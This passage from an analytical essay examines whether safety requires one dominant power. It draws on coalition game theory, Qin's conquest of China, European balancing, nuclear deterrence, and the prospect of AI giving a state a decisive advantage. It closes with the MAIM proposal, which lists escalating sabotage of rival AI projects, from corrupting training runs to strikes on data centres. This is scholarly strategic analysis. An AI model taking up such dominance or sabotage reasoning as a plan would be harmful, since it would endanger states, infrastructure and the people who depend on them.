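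Any members who together have more than half of the group's power can eliminate the rest. The survivors can then do the same to each other, and no promise to stop is binding. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller coalition within it both has more than half of its power and is itself self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, one applies it to the smallest coalitions first. A single person is self-enforcing because nobody is left to turn on him.

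If several self-enforcing coalitions are strong enough to take over, the one with the least total power does so. Members divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants partners who are as weak as possible.

Suppose that everyone has nearly, but not exactly, the same power. A group of two is unstable because the stronger member has more than half of the power and eliminates the other. A group of three is stable because, although any two members could eliminate the third, the weaker of the two knows that he would be next. A group of four is unstable because three members can eliminate the fourth and then form a stable group. The same is true of groups of five and six, since even in a group of six the strongest three have just over half of the power. A group of seven is stable because no three members have a majority, and any four, five or six who eliminated the others would form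 an unstable group.

In general, if k members can form a lasting coalition, every larger group of up to 2k members contains k people who can take over. The next lasting size is 2k + 1, so the lasting sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

In Jordan's game, by contrast, the equal divisions that last are those among 1, 2, 4 or 8 people. The results differ because two robbers in Jordan's game can become exactly equal by adjusting their shares of the loot, while two generals in the second model cannot do this with their troops, so one is always a little stronger. Three near-equals are therefore unstable in Jordan's game but stable in the second model. If members had exactly equal power in the second model, pairs would last there too, and its list would also be 1, 2, 4, 8.

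In a group of three, members A, B and C have powers 3, 4 and 5. C, the strongest, has less than half of the total power of 12, and no pair would last, so the trio is self-enforcing. A fourth member, D, then joins.

If D has a power of 2.5, the total is 14.5. Every trio has more than half of that and is self-enforcing, since no member has more than half of the trio's power. The weakest trio is A, B and D, with 9.5. They take over and eliminate C, the strongest of the four.

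If D has a power of 10, the total is 22. A, B and C have 12 between them, which is enough to eliminate D. None of them would rather join D, because D would have more than half the power in any coalition with one or two of them and would then eliminate its partners. If D has a power of 13, the total is 25 and D rules alone.

One can work out the other cases in the same way, leaving aside exact ties:

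| D's power | Who rules | What happens to D |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | A, B and C | They eliminate D |
| Between 1 and 5 | A, B and D | D shares power |
| Between 5 and 12 | A, B and C | They eliminate D |
| More than 12 | D alone | D is dominant |

Gaining power can therefore endanger an actor until its power passes a threshold. With a power of 10, D would be safer if it gave up more than half, provided the others could see that it had. D could also try to get from 5 to 12 before the others reacted. A government or company whose AI was improving quickly might face a similar choice, and so might its rivals.

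The results also depend on how easy it is to attack. Acemoglu and colleagues consider purges that need more than a bare majority of power. If a purge needed 70% of the power, near-equals could form lasting coalitions of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 members. If it needed 95%, every group of up to 19 would last, because even 18 members could not throw out the nineteenth. A strong enough advantage for defence thus lets many holders of power coexist without anyone above them.

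### A fixed order of strength

Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) models a world without coalitions. Everyone is ranked by strength, and anyone can take anything from anyone weaker. The strongest person takes the things he likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. Nobody then wants anything he is able to take, so the outcome is stable. It is also efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Economists often praise markets for this property, and the model is partly meant to show that a world ruled by force can have it too.

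In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the weak keep something only because each person can consume a limited amount. They accept that without this limit the strongest person would take everything. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can only eat and use so much, though they agree that the desire for wealth as a source of influence or status may have no limit. The assumption can also be read as a limit on how much a person can guard.

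Minds that could turn any amount of matter into more thought would have no such limit. The three-step argument's first assumption is that people grow without end, so in this model it removes the only protection the weak have from the strong. But a dominant actor with modest wants would leave the weak plenty.

### What growth and cost change

In both coalition models, only relative power matters. If everyone's strength doubles, the same divisions of power hold and the same players fall. No one becomes less safe if everyone grows at the same rate, however much they grow, but unequal growth can upset any balance. This counts against the claim that great power in many hands is dangerous in itself, but the models can't refute it because their players attack only for gain. Yudkowsky's aggressor might destroy its neighbours even if it gained nothing, and growth would increase the harm it could do.

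If wealth is power, a division in which one actor owns everything is stable. A coalition with only one member is also stable. This stability protects only the owner or the sole member, because everyone else has already lost everything or is gone. These results support part of the argument's third step, but other divisions are stable too.

The most unrealistic assumption is that attacks destroy nothing and always succeed. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) instead assumes that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning all of a territory, and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original value to this state and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the other. Both do better than they would by fighting if the first state gets between 48% and 68% of the territory. A range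 of divisions can therefore hold, not only the exact fractions in Jordan's result.

Moderate losses from war do not always protect the weaker side. Suppose a state that owns 60% of the territory has a 95% chance of winning a war. After accounting for the losses, fighting is worth 76% of the territory to it, so it can demand more land, and the other state would do better to give way than to fight. The new land may make the first state even stronger. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which each concession leads to further demands in this way, so one state could become dominant without a war.

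Losses from fighting do not automatically prevent gangs from forming either. When two of three equals rob the third, each gains a sixth of all the wealth, half of what he already has. To deter them, the victim must be able to inflict a larger loss on each attacker, even in defeat. (Nuclear deterrence relies on such retaliation.) Foresight still protects the small holders when war is destructive, since the expected losses are one more reason not to help someone who will attack you next.

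The models so far also assume that everyone knows everyone else's strength. If a state is unsure how strong its opponent is, a generous offer may give away more than necessary, while a small one risks war. The state will usually accept some risk of war. Powell thinks this explains how many wars begin but not why some last for years, because by then each side has a good idea of what the other can do. He also points out that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler's aims and concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him.

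### Promises that a stronger party would not keep

If fighting is wasteful and both sides know the odds, they should always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Powell argues that they sometimes fight anyway because a state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to keep the deal afterwards.

For example, suppose two states share an income of 1 a year for two years. A war in the first year would destroy a fifth of each year's income and give the winner the rest. The declining state would have an 80% chance of winning this year but only 20% next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.28. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most all of this year's income, which is 1. Next year it could insist on only what it could then expect from fighting, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Waiting would therefore give it at most 1.16, so it attacks.

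Both states would be better off than at war if the declining one got 1.5 over the two years and the rising one got 0.5, since war is worth only 0.32 to the rising state. But the rising state would have to hand over half of its income next year, when nobody could force it to. Powell writes that the once-weak party "is certain to want to renege" if the shift in power is large and rapid enough.

Peace is possible if the shift in power is smaller or war is more destructive. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, waiting could bring it 1.4. If war destroyed two fifths of the income, an attack would be worth 0.96, and this year's income alone would be enough to prevent it.

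Powell argues, in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary, that an advantage to striking first has the same effect as a shift in power, because a state that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. This fits Hobbes's "anticipation", which can occur without either side being ambitious or mistaken.

Powell describes another cause of war, the cost of maintaining a lasting balance. A state may have to pay for an army indefinitely to deter attack. If that costs more than a war to remove the threat, the state may choose war even though the balance is holding.

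The commitment problem can also prevent growth that would benefit everyone. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds production to Jordan's game. Moving resources to those who would use them best could increase total output, but the current owners may block the move because they would lose power along with the resources.

Later research has qualified Powell's account. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* gives a condition under which fairly slow shifts in power can also lead to preventive war if they last long enough. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that a rising state in Fearon's and Powell's models should keep the peace until it is stronger, yet Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War. The models explain why a declining state might attack, but Germany's and Japan's decisions need another explanation.

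The problem becomes much worse if the rising party may become dominant for good. Suppose the example lasts 100 years, the declining party will get nothing after the first year, and war leaves the winner half of each year's income. Fighting is worth 50 years' income times the chance of winning, while waiting is worth at most one year's income, so even a 3% chance of winning makes an attack worthwhile. But if war would destroy 99% of the income, even certain victory would be worth no more than one year's income in peace.

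The weaker party's expectations of the stronger one matter nearly as much. If it were sure of keeping a tenth of the income in every later year, waiting could be worth 10.9, and it would attack only if its chance of winning were above about 22%. Hanson feared that rivals would treat a project to build a guarantor as a declaration of war. Judging by these numbers, the builders could reduce that danger by guaranteeing everyone a decent share. But they would have to convince their rivals while those rivals could still fight, and by Powell's reasoning a promise would not be enough.

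## Ancient China and early modern Europe: one system unified, one stayed divided

In Jordan's model, the weak survive because each foresees that he would be the next victim. Real states have had to judge that danger while quarrelling with each other and unsure who was strongest. In China, seven major states competed, and by 221 BC one of them, Qin, had conquered the other six. In Europe, the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each came close enough to dominating the continent to frighten their neighbours, but all of them failed.

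The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui compares the two systems in the article *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) and the book *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). She dates the Chinese system from 656 BC, when most of its major powers first fought in the same war, and the European one from the French invasion of Italy in 1494–95 to Napoleon's defeat in 1815. Both consisted of sovereign territorial states that fought, sent envoys and changed allies. Based on the European record, many international relations theorists expect threatened states to combine against any state that might dominate them all. Hui asks why this "balancing" failed in China.

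### How Qin conquered its six rivals

For more than three centuries, balancing worked in China too. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overreached, and fell to a neighbour in 473. Wei tried to dominate next, and Qi defeated it. Qin, on the western edge, mostly stayed on the defensive and lost valuable land along the Yellow River to Wei.

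In 356 BC Qin began the reforms associated with its minister Shang Yang. It removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit, in a hierarchy that reached down through counties and villages to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, then taxed away almost everything above subsistence. It conscripted the male population, rewarded soldiers for victories with land and honours, and punished deserters with torture or death. Most of these ideas came from other states, especially Wei, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

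The reforms turned Qin from a defensive state into an aggressive one. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, and 51 of the 95 from then until 221 BC. It won 47 of those 51. To limit the cost of distant campaigns, it took nearby land first and used each gain as a base for the next.

Diplomats proposed an alliance of the weaker states as early as the 330s BC, but other states responded jointly to Qin's 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did little lasting damage. Its six rivals were also busy fighting each other, in 27 of the 95 wars. They had reason to doubt that Qin was the main danger, because Qi was stronger until about 288 BC. Qin helped turn the others against Qi, and an alliance crushed Qi in 284. After that, Qin was clearly the main threat, but several of the states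 that might have resisted it were already too weak.

Qin also made separate deals, and often broke them. In 312 BC it faced an alliance between Chu and Qi, the two strongest states. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks and lost 600 *li* and two cities, while Qi looked on. In 279 BC Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could attack Chu without an enemy behind it. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. In 262 BC Qin attacked Zhao, which held out for two years. Qin then bribed high officials in Zhao to have its best commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat.

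By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system. Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it, but she records that an alliance under a single general from Wei defeated Qin ten years later and drove it back to the Yellow River. So Qin was not yet dominant, since a coalition could still resist it. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no later alliance was effective.

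Qin moved fast from 236 BC. Its strategist Li Si warned the king that the other states might recover and form another alliance if he went on taking land piece by piece. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. It could absorb whole kingdoms because the reforms that had helped them fight had also given them bureaucracies, which Qin turned into new prefectures and counties.

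### The dynasty fell, but the empire came back

The king of Qin took the title of First Emperor, and his dynasty lasted fifteen years. With no rival left to balance against him, he started expensive campaigns on several frontiers at once. To sustain them, he imposed heavy taxes, military service and forced labour on his subjects. Obeying could mean starvation or death, so they had little to lose by rebelling. When he died in 210 BC, revolts broke out across the empire, and the dynasty collapsed in 206.

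After a civil war, the Han dynasty rebuilt a single empire, which Hui thinks was much easier because the Qin had left a centralised administration. Later dynasties did the same. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, by the economists Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), cites an estimate that China was under one government for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BC to the founding of the republic in 1911, or about 54% of the time. They call this record unparalleled, but it still means that China was divided for almost a thousand years.

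The Qin collapse bears directly on the claim that lasting safety needs one dominant actor. The Qin were overthrown by their own subjects, not a foreign power, and people who had escaped the wars between the kingdoms then lived through a civil war. One-man rule over all China lasted in the sense that somebody kept restoring it, but individual rulers could lose power quickly.

### Three failed bids for Europe

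The Habsburg emperor Charles V, who reigned from 1519 to 1556, got most of his lands through marriages and inheritance. He ruled them as separate kingdoms and had to fight France, the Ottoman Empire and Protestant princes in Germany, often at the same time. Francis I of France allied with the Ottoman sultan against him in 1536. When Charles abdicated, he divided his territories between his son and his brother.

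Hui puts much of the blame on how the Habsburgs and their French rivals paid for war. They hired mercenaries from military contractors, borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. She calls these "self-weakening expedients" because they brought in soldiers and cash quickly but made the state poorer and less able to govern. Lenders took over tax revenue for years ahead, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed part of the rest. Unpaid armies mutinied. Both powers could often win battles against weaker neighbours but could rarely hold their conquests or profit from them.

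If a campaign costs 15 and captures a province that produces 20, the conqueror comes out stronger only by collecting more than three quarters of that output. Qin's officials could tax and conscript a new county much like an old one, so each conquest helped fund the next. A Habsburg or French king who collected only a third would have been weaker after winning.

Louis XIV, who ruled France until 1715, fought a series of coalitions that usually included the Dutch, the English and the Austrian Habsburgs. The last of these wars, from 1701 to 1714, left his grandson on the Spanish throne but kept the French and Spanish crowns separate.

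Napoleon came closest. The French Revolution had swept away venal offices and introduced direct rule, national taxation and universal conscription, so for the first time a major European power resembled Qin. Hui thinks that by 1810 he was on the verge of taking Europe down the Chinese path, and she gives several reasons why he failed:

- Revolutionary France alarmed everyone from the beginning, whereas for decades Qin had looked like one ambitious state among several.
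- Napoleon relied on allies. He invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 men, half of them supplied by other states. Qin had raised as many for its final war on Chu from its own population, although France had more people than all the Warring States combined.
- Because he wanted defeated states as allies, he could not cripple them. Qin slaughtered beaten armies so that its enemies could not recover, while Prussia and Austria rebuilt theirs and turned on him.
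- The states he conquered had weaker administrations than China's, which made them harder to absorb.
- Britain could borrow cheaply from its own public, and used the money to draw his allies away.

Some historians say that overexpansion defeated Napoleon and that balancing against him was weak. Hui answers that anyone who wants to rule a whole system has to attack neutrals and former friends sooner or later, so what matters is attacking them in the right order. Qin took on its rivals one at a time, while Napoleon invaded Russia when he was still fighting Britain and a guerrilla war in Spain.

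New methods spread in both systems, with different results. Qin copied its neighbours' reforms and overtook them, and by then they had lost too much land and too many soldiers to catch up. In Europe, bad methods spread first. The Habsburgs adopted France's practices of borrowing and selling public offices, which kept both rivals weak. When France later reformed, its enemies survived long enough to respond. The spread of innovations therefore protects a balance of power only if the states that are behind have the time and resources to copy them.

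### Why threatened states do not combine

Stopping a would-be conqueror benefits every state he threatens, including those that did nothing to help. Each therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the fighting to others.

Suppose six states face a conqueror, and survival is worth 10 to each of them. A state that joins an alliance loses 2 and raises every state's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. Its own gain is only 1.5, so it stays out, even though its help would be worth 9 to the group. If all six joined, each would lose 2 and gain 9. If survival were worth 20 instead, each state would gain 3 by joining and still lose only 2, so the alliance would form. But the conqueror could then detach any member with a credible offer worth slightly more than 1. He would need to bribe only a few of them, and he might break his promise afterward, as happened to Chu.

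To find out how often this problem defeats balancing, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked outside modern Europe. The same nine scholars wrote the companion book, which sets out their method and cases: Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*. Theorists had developed the idea of balancing from European evidence, so more European evidence could not show that it holds everywhere. The group made eight case studies:

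- Assyria and the Middle East, 900–600 BC
- the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BC
- the Greek world and the rise of Rome, around 200 BC
- Rome's republican constitution and its expansion
- India, about 600–232 BC
- China before 221 BC
- the Americas, 1400–1800
- East Asia, 1300–1900

For each case they asked whether power stayed divided among two or more great states, and whether states at least tried to balance, either by forming alliances or by copying the leader's methods. In their cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Free-riding and uncertainty about which states were dangerous weakened alliances. An alliance against the old leader could also help a new leader rise, as the attack on Qi helped Qin. States struggled to copy successful reforms because powerful people at home stood to lose from them. Reviewing four books on the subject in 2009,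 the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, that the evidence ruled out the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory.

These results refute the claim that balances of power always restore themselves, but they are weaker evidence that a single dominant actor is the natural end state. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over other states' foreign policy, and class a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. A state can meet that standard without being able to defeat every possible coalition. Assyria's control over neighbouring Babylonia kept changing, and several of the hegemons fell, including Assyria before 600 BC and eventually Rome. The eight cases, two of them about Rome, are also not a random sample, and successful empires tend to leave better records than the states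 they absorbed.

### What geography explains

Perhaps geography mattered more than Qin's skill and Europe's bad finances. Jared Diamond popularised the argument that mountains, peninsulas and islands split Europe into separate strongholds, while China had a large open core. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to edge, and made every hexagon an independent state in 1000 BC. They then ran the simulation in five-year steps to AD 1500.

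In each step a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, more often if its land is fertile. If two different states own the hexagons, they fight, and a winner annexes the one in dispute. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

Yᵢ / (Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1 / (1 + g),

where Y is the total farm output of a state's land and g measures how difficult the ground and climate are. A state with three times its opponent's output wins 75% of the time where g is zero. In very rugged country, where g is 2, it wins only 25% of the time, and two wars in three have no winner. Victories make a state richer and so more likely to win again, though hexagons on its borders sometimes break away.

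To measure unity, the economists square each state's share of a region and add up the results. One state holding everything scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. They ran the simulation 30 times and averaged the scores, then repeated it without some of the geographical differences:

| Version | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Passes 0.5 around AD 500 and approaches 1 by 1500 | Still about 0.2 in 1500 |
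| No obstacles from climate | Unifies faster than Europe | More unified by the end than in the standard version |
| No obstacles from land, sea or climate | Unifies first | Catches up a few centuries later, conquered from the east |
| Equally fertile land everywhere | Almost as in the standard version | Almost as in the standard version |
| No obstacles and equally fertile land | No longer unifies earlier | Unifies at a similar pace |

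Since 1 is the highest possible score, an average close to 1 means nearly every run ended with one state holding nearly all of China. An average of 0.2 means at most six of the 30 runs ended with Europe fully united, and probably far fewer, since divided runs also add to the average. Either rough terrain or the location of fertile land alone is enough to produce the difference between the regions. China has more mountains than Europe, but they lie around its productive northern plain instead of cutting through it.

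Hui had objected to geographic explanations on the grounds that China's rivers and mountain ranges protected separate states for centuries. She also doubted that military technology explained the difference, since it would be odd for swords and crossbows to favour conquest and heavy artillery to favour defence. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues dispute her own explanation, arguing that other Warring States adopted reforms like Qin's, so reform alone cannot account for China's unification.

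The two accounts are compatible if they answer different questions. States in the simulation have no strategy, allies or reforms, and the standard version never produces an empire that starts in Qin's homeland in the north-west. Empires start there only after the economists add the effects of the steppe and the region's easily worked soil. Qin also united the Chinese heartland some seven centuries before the average run passes the halfway mark, though the simulation's China includes much more of the south than Qin held. So geography may explain why China kept reuniting, while reform and diplomacy may explain why Qin united it first. Rome's history supports the geographical explanation. Rome also left behind roads, laws and the memory of a single empire, but after it fell nobody ruled most of Europe again for long.

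The economists expect that adding alliances would widen the gap. Europe had several centres of similar strength around which a coalition could form. In China, the state that held the northern plain was so strong that its neighbours were often better off submitting.

### Surviving systems and dead members

A balance among great powers can last for centuries while states within it disappear. In the third century BC, Lü Buwei, chancellor of Qin, wondered why China's states had dwindled from tens of thousands in legendary times to a handful in his own. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795 until it ceased to exist, while the division of power among the three remained stable. Such partitions can preserve a balance because, if each great power takes a similar share, none gains on the others.

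The second step of the argument for a dominant actor, that great power in many hands leaves nobody safe, therefore can't be judged only by whether balances hold or fail. Europe's system kept its strongest members fairly safe for three centuries but protected the small ones much less. When a kingdom was destroyed, most of its inhabitants usually lived on under new rulers, but if the members of a system are individual people, or minds like those in Yudkowsky's proposal, losing one means a death.

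Europe's record also covers less time than China's. Hui's European period lasted 320 years. At the same point in the Chinese system, in 336 BC, seven major states were still independent and Qi looked like the strongest. Europe also avoided domination in the world wars, but with help from Russia at its edge and the United States beyond it. New powers from outside had often restored the European balance, but a system that already covers the whole world cannot count on them.

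Qin took 135 years to go from its first reforms to its last conquest, so its rivals had several generations to notice and respond. An actor that rose much faster would give its rivals less time. Qin's power also depended on farmers, soldiers and officials, who could desert or revolt, and eventually did. Finally, attackers in both systems could hope to win without being ruined in return, because a state that had lost its army had little left to strike back with, whereas a state with nuclear weapons could still retaliate.

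## Nuclear deterrence and the proposal to copy it for AI

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to rule the world. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used them against another of the nine. Both facts seem to count against the claim that lasting safety needs one dominant actor, though American restraint during the monopoly is weaker evidence than it looks.

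### The American monopoly

According to declassified American government figures, the United States had 2 nuclear bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in 1949. For most of this time the bombs were stored as separate parts. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for giving up the US monopoly on nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working. The authority would have had the final say over every government on nuclear matters, though it would have depended on member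 states for soldiers.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months before settling the controls. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while America still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have disarmed America before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. This was the commitment problem again, since neither side could bind itself to carry out the later steps. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and may never have meant to accept a plan that ended it. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

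Other people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The game theorist John von Neumann favoured attacking it outright.

The United States may have held back because it was unwilling to conquer its rivals, but there is good evidence that it was unable to. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but it did not expect surrender, and it thought Soviet armies could still advance into Western Europe. Lesser threats also had limited effect. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when it had no atomic bomb. The United States sent bombers of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima to Britain,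 though none of them could carry an atomic weapon. It broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

There is also some evidence that American leaders were unwilling to attack. NSC-68, a strategy paper that officials wrote for President Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war because Americans would find it repugnant and because it would probably not make the Soviet government give in. That September Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, and the Air Force suspended a general who had offered to carry one out. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads against some 200 Soviet ones, and it still did not attack. But the Soviet Union could by then have devastated Western Europe in reply, so even in that decade American restraint doesn't show what the country's leaders would have done if they could have won with few losses.

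Although the United States had a monopoly on one weapon in 1949, it was not a dominant actor, because it could hurt its rival but not subdue it. Its conduct is poor evidence of how a government would act if its AI could disarm every rival with little loss to itself.

### When shared possession holds

A state has a second-strike capability if it could retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first attack. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that states used to have to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities, and that nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons mean that nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger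 side tends to win. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weak state may outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome.

Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of disarming its rival completely. Success brings a gain *G*, while failure brings retaliation and a loss *L*. Deterrence holds as long as

*p* × *G* < (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *L* / (*G* + *L*).

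If the gain is 100 and the loss 1,000, the attacker needs a chance of success above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses nearly the same formula but adds a second loss, which the attacker suffers whether or not the strike works. If that second loss is 10, the threshold rises to about 92%.

The attacker must destroy nearly everything, which is much harder than destroying most of it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at best 90% of the known missiles in Cuba. If there had been thirty, at least three would have survived.

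Better tracking and missile defence could push an attacker over the threshold. Suppose the rival has ten submarines, one survivor is enough to inflict the whole loss, and the attacker's chance against each is independent of the others:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of stopping a survivor's missiles | Submarines | Chance of escaping retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 10 | 60% |
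| 99% | 0% | 10 | 90.4% |
| 95% | 90% | 10 | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 20 | 90.5% |

If a rival has ten submarines, fairly good tracking and fairly good missile defence together make an attack worthwhile, though neither would alone. If the rival builds ten more, the attack's chance of success falls back just below the threshold. This assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others', but a single flaw in the rival's command network might disable all twenty at once.

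The threshold also depends on the stakes. If victory meant lasting control of the world and a leader valued that at 10,000, a 9% chance of success would be enough. Fear also lowers the threshold. A leader who sees an even chance that the other side is about to strike first expects to lose 500 by waiting, so attacking looks better at any chance of success above 45%. Two governments that are quite safe from each other in an ordinary year can therefore be in great danger during a crisis, even if their weapons haven't changed.

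### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Some writers expect AI to end this balance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment consider three ways AI might end the balance. It might find every weapon at once, disable the networks that command them, or make missile defence work.

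Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do enough of this. Finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same moment would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to all work as planned, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. An AI might calculate a 99% chance of success, but its owner could not check the figure. If the true chance against each of ten submarines were 90% instead of 99%, the chance of destroying all ten would fall from 90% to 35%.

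The defender can also make the task harder at little expense by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and sending orders in codes from printed tables. It can decide where to send its forces by a private coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict. If the oceans became transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy hunters cannot follow. A missile shield would not stop a small bomb that agents had smuggled into a port years earlier. Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could control people's minds, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries.

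In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that humans guessing what a superintelligence could do to their weapons might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to confident predictions of dominance. Fearon also describes specific countermeasures that defenders of the dominance view can try to rebut, while a general appeal to greater intelligence offers nothing specific to rebut.

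His case is weaker on timing. Building submarines and rewiring command systems takes years, and he accepts that the speed of the response depends on politics. A state would have time for all of this if its rival improved slowly, but if the rival leapt ahead suddenly, it might have time to do little more than disperse its bombers. (The next section discusses how long leads in AI last.) The countermeasures also carry risks, since a bomb hidden in a foreign harbour could go off by accident.

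### Accidents and the long run

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The ships' crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were low, and its captain apparently thought war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it, though accounts of the conversation differ.

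On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

The inequality above describes a leader who weighs gains against losses and knows the facts. In both cases, the people closest to the weapons had the facts wrong. A secure second strike reduces this danger, because a government that is sure some of its weapons will survive can wait to see whether an alarm is real. It doesn't remove the danger, since B-59 was itself the kind of hidden submarine that makes retaliation certain.

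More than one country has had nuclear weapons for 77 years, and there has been no nuclear war. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through that period would have been 46%, so the record cannot rule out a risk that high. At that rate, the chance of lasting 500 years is below 1%. A 90% chance of lasting that long requires an annual risk below about one in 4,700. Rendall and colleagues call the eventual failure of deterrence a "statistical near-certainty". That follows if the annual risk stays above some fixed level, as with Yudkowsky's deck of cards, but not if governments keep reducing it fast enough.

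Deterrence also works only on attackers who can be identified and have something to lose. Fearon thinks that if AI let anybody design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try it. The threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who wants to die or whom nobody can trace. The nuclear record is therefore much better evidence that power is safe when a few actors hold it, each with a territory and a population to protect, than that it is safe when everyone does.

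### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a version of deterrence for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state close to having the only superintelligence threatens all the others, because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and they may die along with it if it loses control. In their view, the other states will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and because every state expects this, none makes a serious bid for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

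Under MAIM, rivals would enforce limits on each other's growth, so none would have to be dominant. The drawback is that each could grow only as far as the others would tolerate.

The threats escalate in steps, each of which gives the other side a chance to back down. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres. It could then fire missiles at data centres and power stations, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI.

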